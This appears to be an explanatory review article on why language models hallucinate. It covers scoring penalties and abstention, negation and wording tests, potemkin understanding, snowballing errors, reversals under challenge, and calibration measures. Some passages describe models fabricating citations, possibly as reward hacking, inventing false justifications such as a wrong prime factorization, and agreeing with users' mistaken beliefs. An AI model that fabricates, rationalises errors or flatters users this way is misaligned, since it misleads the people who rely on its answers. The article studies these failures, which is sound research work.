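Now suppose that a wrong answer costs λ points. Answering earns 1 point with probability *q* and loses λ points with probability 1 − *q*, so the average score is

*q* − (1 − *q*)λ

This is above zero when *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Setting λ = *t*/(1 − *t*) makes that cutoff equal to a chosen threshold *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when *q* is above *t*.

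The table applies this to the invented AES model. It assumes that the model answers yes and that its 0.7 is calibrated.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score for "yes" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 | Abstain |

The incentive is to give the best guess, which for this model is always "yes". If it samples its answer instead, its expected accuracy by its own probabilities falls from 70% to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, which is worse under every scoring rule in the table. Grading can therefore explain why the model answers at all and why it doesn't hedge, but not why it says "no".

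Penalties also don't prevent errors that come from a stable false belief. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.99, its expected score for that answer is 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.9 at the highest threshold in the table, so it should answer, even though "no" is wrong and loses 9 points every time.

### Telling the model the rules

Some human exams have penalized wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues proposed in the preprint that benchmarks state the penalty in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because it will lose 3 points for a wrong answer. They wanted to add this to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, because a separate hallucination benchmark would have little influence while many others reward guessing.

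Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because otherwise developers must decide in advance how often a model should abstain. A model that rarely abstains does better than one that abstains often if the penalty is low, but worse if it is high. When the question states the penalty, a single model can do well at either level by adjusting how often it abstains.

The *Nature* paper broadens this into "open-rubric" evaluation, which covers any question that makes clear how errors and abstentions are graded. The preprint's template centres on a confidence threshold for the model to follow, whereas an open rubric can just state the scores, such as 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. These scores create the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for errors, because in both cases answering scores better on average only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Ordinary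 accuracy can also have an open rubric, if the question states that only right answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess. The preprint had already suggested similar wording for that case, so the two proposals overlap.

The larger addition is an experiment in which Kalai and colleagues used the SimpleQA questions to test a simple way of reducing hallucinations in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

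When the question included no scoring rule, the method reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who judged models by accuracy would reject the method. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. With an open rubric and no penalty, it raised every score slightly (from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini).

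Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so in that case the models instead picked the better of their two answers. The gain in plain accuracy therefore didn't come from abstaining. The method also improved all four scores when the graders applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, so penalties alone provide much of the incentive. The open rubric also lets the same model be bold when wrong answers carry no penalty and cautious when they do.

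Without the method, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions included the scoring rules. They would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, rather than from incentives. They say a transformer must always produce a continuation, so it can't choose between guessing and withholding an answer. In their view, its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge, and a better benchmark could at most teach it to imitate abstention. They propose an external system that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. In their experiments, this system achieved perfect abstention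 precision.

However, a model can also continue with "I don't know", and the *Nature* paper's figures suggest that models can do so selectively. When instructed to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. Without that instruction, it answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. By abstaining more, it lost about 6 percentage points of right answers and avoided about 56 points of wrong ones. That would be very unlikely if its abstentions were unrelated to whether it had the answer. The success of an external database also doesn't show that it is the only approach that can work.

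The two sides agree on more than the rebuttal's title suggests. Ackermann and Emanuilov blame hallucinations on sparse regions of the training data, where the rare-fact theorem also predicts errors. Kalai and colleagues write in their blog post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that errors begin in pretraining and persist because of grading.

The 6 points of lost right answers are a small example of a problem that Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Better incentives can't make a model abstain on exactly its wrong answers if its confidence doesn't separate them from its right ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical of published results. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right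 answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or more.

They conclude that developers often won't accept this trade-off, and that a model should instead hedge the answers it is unsure of to match its confidence. This is compatible with penalising confident errors, but it needs a more detailed scoring system. Kalai and colleagues accept that dividing answers into right, wrong and abstained is a simplification, and they would like benchmarks to handle answers such as "I would guess" too.

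Wei Xing, an assistant professor, objects to the proposed thresholds on commercial grounds. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that checking whether the model is sure enough to answer takes more computing power than guessing. According to Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the thresholds would reduce hallucinations but harm the user experience.

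This is mainly an objection to the remedy. If users do punish abstention, that is one more incentive to guess, which makes the original diagnosis more plausible. Yona and colleagues also point out that a model can flag a single date or line of code as doubtful and still answer the rest. An open rubric lets each product set its own level of caution, so a trivia app could use a lower threshold than a medical one. How users react is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

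Ravikumar supports changing the benchmarks but thinks this is not enough. Benchmarks influence which models developers select, and sometimes how they train them, but they don't control what a company rewards in its product.

### From theory to real models

Fake citations can help test whether models fabricate because they lack the information or because training has encouraged it. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) wrote 900 questions about well-known sources, real but obscure sources, and sources that don't exist. A model that merely lacks information should behave similarly on obscure and non-existent sources, since it can produce neither. If rewards drive the fabrication, its behaviour should differ between them, because the honest answers would differ.

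Across 12 versions of openly available models, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. These results fit the incentive account. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. It wasn't, and adding three more models didn't change that result.

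Another, simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that has learned to supply citations on request may supply them whether or not it has real ones. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Settling it would take an experiment that changes only the reward during training.

The theorems can't settle it either, and they don't predict how often a released model will be wrong. They give minimum error rates for base models under idealised conditions. Making a forecast from the rare-fact bound would require the singleton rate for the relevant type of fact and the value of δ after post-training. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) derives a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more questions, but it also doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate, and it doesn't analyse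 users' incentives.

The theorems also don't describe what happens inside the network. They apply to anything that assigns probabilities to texts, however it computes them. They can't be used to distinguish an unstable guess from overridden knowledge if both give the wrong answer the same probability, even though a model that guesses needs better knowledge and a model that overrides what it knows needs to use that knowledge better.

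## Contradictions found by asking the same thing in different ways

Asking about the same fact in different ways, and checking whether the answers agree, can help distinguish a model that lacks the fact from one that has it but fails to use it. If a model is right in most wordings and wrong in one, that suggests it has the fact but something overrode it. The oldest tests of this kind just add the word "not".

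### Early tests

BERT is an early Google model that fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave BERT "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". Its top choice for both was "fly", with a higher probability after "cannot" (about 0.74) than after "can" (about 0.61).

BERT didn't always ignore the "not". For "Lexus is not owned by", it switched from Toyota to Ferrari, which makes the sentence true. The larger version of BERT kept the same top word after "not" was added in almost none to 54% of cases, depending on the type of fact.

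Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for a model to learn from, so they trained a new BERT on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It still got only about 20% of unseen sentences right. When they then trained it to label sentences as true or false, it got all of them right, which showed that the network could learn negation even though predicting missing words hadn't taught it.

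A single stray word could also make BERT answer wrongly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", it filled the blank with "talk". Mentioning stream ciphers before asking about AES could in principle have a similar effect.

At the University of Waterloo, Khatun and Brown (2023), in *Reliability Check*, moved from missing words to direct questions. They put 1,268 statements to a GPT-3.5 model, including facts, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Each statement came with four wordings:

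- "Is this true?"
- "Is this true in the real world?"
- A question addressed to "a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge".
- "I think [statement]. Do you think I am right?"

Among statements with a known truth value, the error rate ranged from 4.8% for conspiracy theories to 26% for misconceptions. The plain question "Is this true?" produced 95 errors, while the scientific wording produced 60. With the "I think" wording, the model often agreed with the user, although it still rejected most conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

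Token probability was little help in spotting wrong answers. When Khatun and Brown made the model choose between yes and no, at least 88% of its choices in every category had a probability above 97.5%. For misconceptions, that means more than 40 of the 102 wrong answers were above that level. The model also repeated some errors in every version of the question. It agreed under all four wordings that private browsing stops employers and governments from tracking users, which looks like a stable false belief.

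The format of the answer mattered too. The model was asked in four different wordings whether Earth is the only known planet to support life. When it had to reply with one word, it denied this all four times. When it could write a few sentences, it said yes three times out of four. The longer answers also used a higher temperature, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that larger models were less sensitive to negation, and that the smallest GPT-neo model did best on one test. A survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), gives an example similar to the AES contradiction, in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

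### Negation and wording in current models

The weakness persists. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 pairs of prompts, such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" Any city except New Delhi correctly answers the second. They tested eight models and analyzed only the questions each model had answered correctly without the negation.

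In 37% to 71% of those cases, the model gave the same answer to the negated question. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 39.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52.0%. The open models repeated an answer more often when its original token probability was higher, so they were more likely to make this error on well-learned facts. Here larger models did better, at least within the Gemma 3 family, where the rate fell from 61% in the 4-billion-parameter version to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter version.

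However, these questions are strange, with negated versions such as "What is never the capital of India?" and "Who is by no means the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" The checks covered grammar and clarity but deliberately not naturalness. A person might also answer "New Delhi" to the first, assuming a typing error. The test requires an alternative answer, whereas the AES question calls for a yes or a no, so the test's percentages don't predict how often a model will misclassify AES.

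*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) defines "not" in the prompt so that its meaning is clear. Suppose that *a* is true if *b* is true, *b* is true if *c* is not, *c* is true if *d* is not, and *d* is true if *b* is not. If *b* is true, then *c* must be false and *d* true, which makes *b* false. Assuming that *b* is false also leads to a contradiction. Under one convention for "not", *a* is undefined, and under another it counts as true because no consistent assignment makes it false.

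Bao and colleagues tested four such conventions on 120 puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every puzzle right under all four. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters got between 31% and 74% right, depending on the model and convention. Their answers also depended on the order of the rules in more than half of the puzzles, although the order made no logical difference.

Claude Sonnet 5 therefore failed on about two in five oddly worded questions about facts it otherwise got right, but on none of the logic puzzles, which are much harder for people. Strong models can handle negation when the prompt makes clear that it matters, but they still tend to give the usual answer to a question that looks like a familiar one.

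A model can also adjust for a "not" by too little to change its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most of the models tested were nearly perfect on positive prompts and significantly worse on negated ones, even though adding the negation consistently shifted probability in the right direction. For example, a model might give "block" a probability of 0.95 after "AES is a" and 0.60 after "AES is not a", which is a large drop but still leaves "block" as the most likely next word.

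*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not", as in "improbable" and "not probable".

Some apparent contradictions arise because the model answers a different question from the one asked. If a user says, "I believe AES is a stream cipher. Do I believe that AES is a stream cipher?", the right answer is yes. A model that checks the claim about AES instead will say no. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) attributes errors on false beliefs to this confusion and reports that adding one instruction raised accuracy. The error rate depended on the verb, so replacing "I believe" with a near-synonym could change the result.

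### Defining a concept and then misusing it

The tests described so far vary the wording of a single question. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) varies the task instead, testing whether a model that can define a concept can also use it.

Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the misunderstandings. They call such a set a keystone. Any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on the keystone agrees with it everywhere.

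A language model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does. It could then pass the keystone, the questions that would show understanding in a person, and still get other examples wrong. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The concepts included slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models first had to define each concept, and they did so correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it was given three more tasks: deciding whether an example fits the concept, producing an example under given constraints, and editing an example so that it does or doesn't fit.

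The failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Classification is a yes/no task on which guessing gives 50% errors, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate to make 1 mean chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. The table shows the rates without this scaling, along with an invented block-cipher version of each task.

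| Task | Block cipher version | Reported rate | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | "AES uses a key to transform 128-bit blocks. Is it a block cipher?" | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | "Invent a block cipher that works on two-bit blocks." | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | "Change this stream cipher so that it becomes a block cipher." | 0.40 | 40% |

So the models made fewer errors in classification than in the other two tasks, although its reported rate is the highest.

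The first row describes AES because a model asked the question without a description may answer wrongly for lack of a fact about AES. If a model defines "block cipher" correctly, is given the description, and still answers that AES is not a block cipher, it has failed to apply its own definition.

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it answered that they didn't.

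To see how common this was, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate query. They called the rate of disagreement incoherence, again scaled so that 1 means chance. They give the range as 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest value in their table is 0.03, for o3-mini. GPT-4o had the highest, which means it contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini.

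A low incoherence score doesn't mean the model uses the concept correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04, but it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. A model can be consistently wrong, in which case its own judgement won't expose the error.

Another test used questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. After a correct answer, the model wrote related questions, answered them and graded its answers. The grades disagreed with the answers 31% of the time, a scaled failure rate of 0.62. In one case, Claude correctly identified second cousins and then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", but disagreed with that answer when grading it. A disagreement shows that there was an error, but not whether it was in the answer or the grade.

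### How much the definition test proves

One objection is that giving a single definition is too easy a test of understanding. A teacher would also want to see a student use the quadratic formula before concluding that they understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications before counting a concept as mastered, but this improved later performance only modestly. However, their measure of success was strict: a model had to answer ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would do that only 35% of the time.

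A second weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues use examples, rather than human test scores, to support their argument that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. Some of the tasks also depend on judgement, such as spotting a psychological bias in a Reddit post. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current ones.

The results show that these models applied concepts inconsistently, and that a correct definition is poor evidence of correct use. Whether the models "understood" the concepts depends on what counts as understanding. A model that got 72.5% of classifications right could be said to partly understand if understanding comes in degrees, but not if it requires reliable use.

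The results also don't show why a model fails. It would get the same score whether it misread the example, lost track of a constraint, or struggled with syllables and rhymes because it works on tokens rather than sounds.

### One rule tested in five ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to newer models and to rules that a program can check. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. Normally it then applies the rule to one new grid. PotARCin instead has it do five things, each in a fresh context:

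- write a program for the rule
- classify five grid pairs as valid or invalid
- create a valid pair
- repair a broken pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the 400 standard puzzles. They passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of them, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the standard puzzles but nearly twice MiniMax M2.5's score on the five tests.

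Part of the drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass more tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests passes all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. Running five different tests once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for running one test five times.

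That difference is statistically significant but small, and it nearly disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) when the task of creating a pair is excluded. Much of the apparent gap between defining a rule and using it may therefore be ordinary instability, which would also appear if someone repeated a single test. This is a useful correction to the potemkin account, although it comes from one model and 20 puzzles.

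Beger and colleagues also compared the models' programs with their other answers. When the program was correct and the other answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time, so most of the errors did not come from consistently applying a rule that the model had written down. The figure doesn't mean that models contradicted themselves in 79% of all cases, because it leaves out every correct answer. A correct program should also disagree with a wrong answer almost by definition.

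On 50 new puzzles, the five models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. These puzzles were probably harder than the public ones, which some of the models' developers have reported training on. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so more computation might raise the scores. The pass rates don't carry over to a learned concept such as "block cipher", because the puzzles required a model to infer a rule from three or four examples.

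### Committing to an early word

When a model starts its answer with a wrong "No", it often goes on to justify that answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studies this with three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The questions are about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator has represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities.

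GPT-4 began with yes or no 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.4%. But it takes several steps to work out whether a number is prime or a route exists, and a model that begins with yes or no answers before working through them. GPT-4 got only 16.6% right, and ChatGPT 39.9%. Scores below 50% suggest a bias towards one answer rather than random guessing, because the correct answer was the same throughout each set.

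Every wrong answer came with a justification. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballed hallucinations" for claims that a model makes to fit an earlier error but can identify as false.

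The 87% may be somewhat too high. For the prime numbers, the correct answer to the follow-up question was always no, so a model that tended to say no would have scored well. Still, the experiment shows that a false explanation doesn't have to reflect a false belief. If a model denied that AES is a block cipher and added that it "encrypts one bit at a time", it might correctly reject the second claim in a new conversation.

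The obvious remedy is to have the model reason before it answers. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the models made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But they could still make the same kind of mistake while reasoning. In one response, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from a city that had only two, and then invented the third. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a snowballed claim.

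Reasoning models, which do this without being prompted, also show mixed results. OpenAI's o4-mini got 94.8% on the negation puzzles that Bao and colleagues wrote. Its errors mostly involved one convention, where it correctly worked out that part of a puzzle was undefined but then treated that part as false. In the potemkin experiments, DeepSeek-R1 contradicted its own examples less often than DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning, but it was no better at generating examples and was worse at editing them. Reasoning removes many errors that come from answering too soon, but a model can still make a mistake while reasoning and build on it.

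*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested for snowballing in long answers from open models. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In a model with 8 billion, it was 1.71 times as likely. A difficult topic could cause several errors in a row without any snowballing, so Chakrabarti also checked just the answers that mixed true and false claims, and the effect remained.

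The 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smallest model after both true and false claims, but its errors were more clustered. After a true claim, the chance of a false one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after a false claim. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading. Because of the clustering, a confirmed error in a long answer is a better reason to check the next sentence when the answer comes from a larger model than when it comes from a smaller one.

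### Changing an answer under challenge

A model can also contradict itself because someone disagrees with it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this with two-option questions about the latitude of cities. After the model answered, they showed it advice they had invented and attributed to another language model, whose accuracy they gave as anywhere from 50% to 100%. In some conditions the model could see its own first answer, and in others they replaced it with "xx".

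Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B. It changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With no advice and the first answer visible, the model never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

This wasn't simply copying. In another experiment, the model had to pick the even one of two numbers, which it could do perfectly. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible.

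The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues compared its token probabilities with those of an ideal observer who combines the first answer with the advice using Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its answer is *c* and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, the observer's new confidence is

*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

With *c* = 0.92 and *a* = 0.6, this is about 0.88, so the observer should keep the answer. With these values, Gemma changed its answer about half the time when its first answer was hidden. The observer would ignore an adviser no better than a coin toss, but Gemma still switched about half the time at a confidence of 0.77. On average, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, and agreement 1.1 times as far.

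A user who replies "Are you sure? I thought AES was a stream cipher" is a similar adviser with no stated accuracy. If the model then reverses a correct answer, the reversal is only weak evidence that it was unsure, because Gemma also abandoned answers in which it had high confidence. Latitudes of obscure cities are much harder than the AES question, and these models are now old, so a current model could reverse far less often on a familiar fact. A tester can check whether reversals are informative by challenging correct and incorrect answers equally often. If the model reverses both at the same rate, a reversal doesn't indicate which answer is right.

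## Whether confidence tracks correctness

Challenging an answer is an unreliable test, because a model may abandon a right answer as readily as a wrong one. The model's confidence might be a better guide. If wrong answers came with lower token probabilities or lower stated confidence than right ones, software could flag an error such as "No, AES is not a block cipher" before anyone relied on it. How well this works depends on which kind of confidence is measured and on how developers trained the model after pretraining.

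### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. A reliability diagram shows each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 80 are right. The point for that bin lies 15 percentage points below the diagonal. The gap is too large to be bad luck, since a model with a true accuracy of 95% would almost never get fewer than 88 right.

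In the expected calibration error (ECE), each bin's gap counts in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and N is the total. For the 100 answers above, the ECE is 0.15. If the same model also gives 100 answers at 65% confidence and gets 60 right, the gap for those answers is 5 points and the ECE for all 200 is 0.10.

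Averaging can hide problems inside a bin. Suppose half the answers in the top bin have 91% confidence and are all right, while the other half have 99% confidence and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 95%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated, even though the model is more confident in the answers that are less often right. The ECE also changes with the number of bins. Partly for this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score. This score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

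The table compares three invented models that each get 80 of 100 answers right.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.183 |
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 90% for right answers, 40% for wrong ones | 0.16 | 1 | 0.040 |

Like the earlier model that always gave 70%, the model that always gives 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The model in the last row has the worst calibration error of the three, but a user who distrusts every answer with confidence below 50% will catch all 20 mistakes.

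### Early measurements

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the models chose between lettered options, the largest ones gave well-calibrated probabilities across a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Confidence tracked correctness less closely when "none of the above" replaced the last option. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, even when it was right. A model can pick the best of several options by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it must judge whether each one is true. When asked whether AES is a block cipher, a model must also judge whether a claim is true, without alternatives to compare.

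Their true/false test is a closer match. The model saw a question with a proposed answer and judged whether the answer was right. The largest model was well calibrated on this test too, except that it was overconfident near 0% and 100%, where a firm denial would fall.

The model had more trouble judging its own answers. Without solved examples in the prompt, it typically gave "true" a probability close to 50%. It did better after seeing five of its own sampled answers to the same question. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models. This is probably because the mistakes a model makes are the ones it rates as plausible.

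Other early tests show that the same probability can correspond to different accuracy in different models. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on medical exam questions when it gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. Yet *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The two papers used different questions, but GPT-3.5's confidence evidently carried some information about correctness, even though the probabilities were far too high.

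### What post-training changes

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training. The model seemed badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. On a yes/no question, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 0.98 to about 0.83.

Changing the temperature never affects which of two yes/no answers has the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. The RLHF model's probabilities were too extreme, but they still contained much of the information. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause problems that a temperature change can't fix.

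OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) became a standard reference for the same effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that RLHF tends to make models overconfident. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it, so its worse calibration probably came from inflated probabilities rather than lost knowledge. *DiCal* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which was well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and significantly overconfident after it.

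In the broadest comparison, Apple's *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times at temperature 1 and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

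Nearly all the base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were not, and these were usually overconfident. In a comparison of three models descended from Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained only on example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also been through preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated.

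Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of its top answers to those questions, so pretraining should remove the overconfidence if the adjustment is easy to learn. To make the adjustment, the network needs an estimate, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to give each answer.

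Reward-based training has no such correction. As shown earlier, if only right answers earn points, the invented AES model does best by always giving its likelier answer. Suppose it is also 70% sure of its answers to many other questions, and about 70% of them are right. Training then pushes its confidence towards 100% while its accuracy stays at 70%.

Written-out reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics problems, although it made base models underconfident. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but its share of all their answers was well below 100% because some chains of reasoning led to different answers. Post-trained models were underconfident on easier school problems and overconfident on harder competition problems.

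### Stated confidence in recent models

For most users, the practical way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how sure it is. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. On a set of mathematics problems, the models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. They mostly repeated a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong.

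Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration. Calibration error fell, but discrimination did not improve. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of problems to a harder one, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

Larger commercial models do better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and asked 15 models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. A quarter of the questions were about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter required precise calculation, and a quarter asked for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest had answers that were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

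A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence gets an average Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, which is about what a model would get if it always claimed 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. Flash-Lite nearly always stated a confidence either around 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence levels, and its more confident answers were more often right.

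GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. More reasoning seems to help up to the standard setting, but high effort brought no further gain.

The Brier score mixes accuracy with the quality of the confidence, so these scores don't measure calibration alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but Gemini's score matches Claude's to three decimal places. Claude was also underconfident on all four kinds of question, so "best calibrated" here doesn't mean that its percentages matched its accuracy.

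One human volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than Gemini's did, at least when each Brier score is compared with a baseline. A person or model with accuracy *a* who can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best by always stating a confidence of *a*, which gives a baseline score of *a*(1 − *a*). Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so its baseline was 0.143, and its score was 0.040 better. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which gives a baseline of 0.208, but scored 0.105, which is 0.103 better. The volunteer had internet access and a minute per question, and one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

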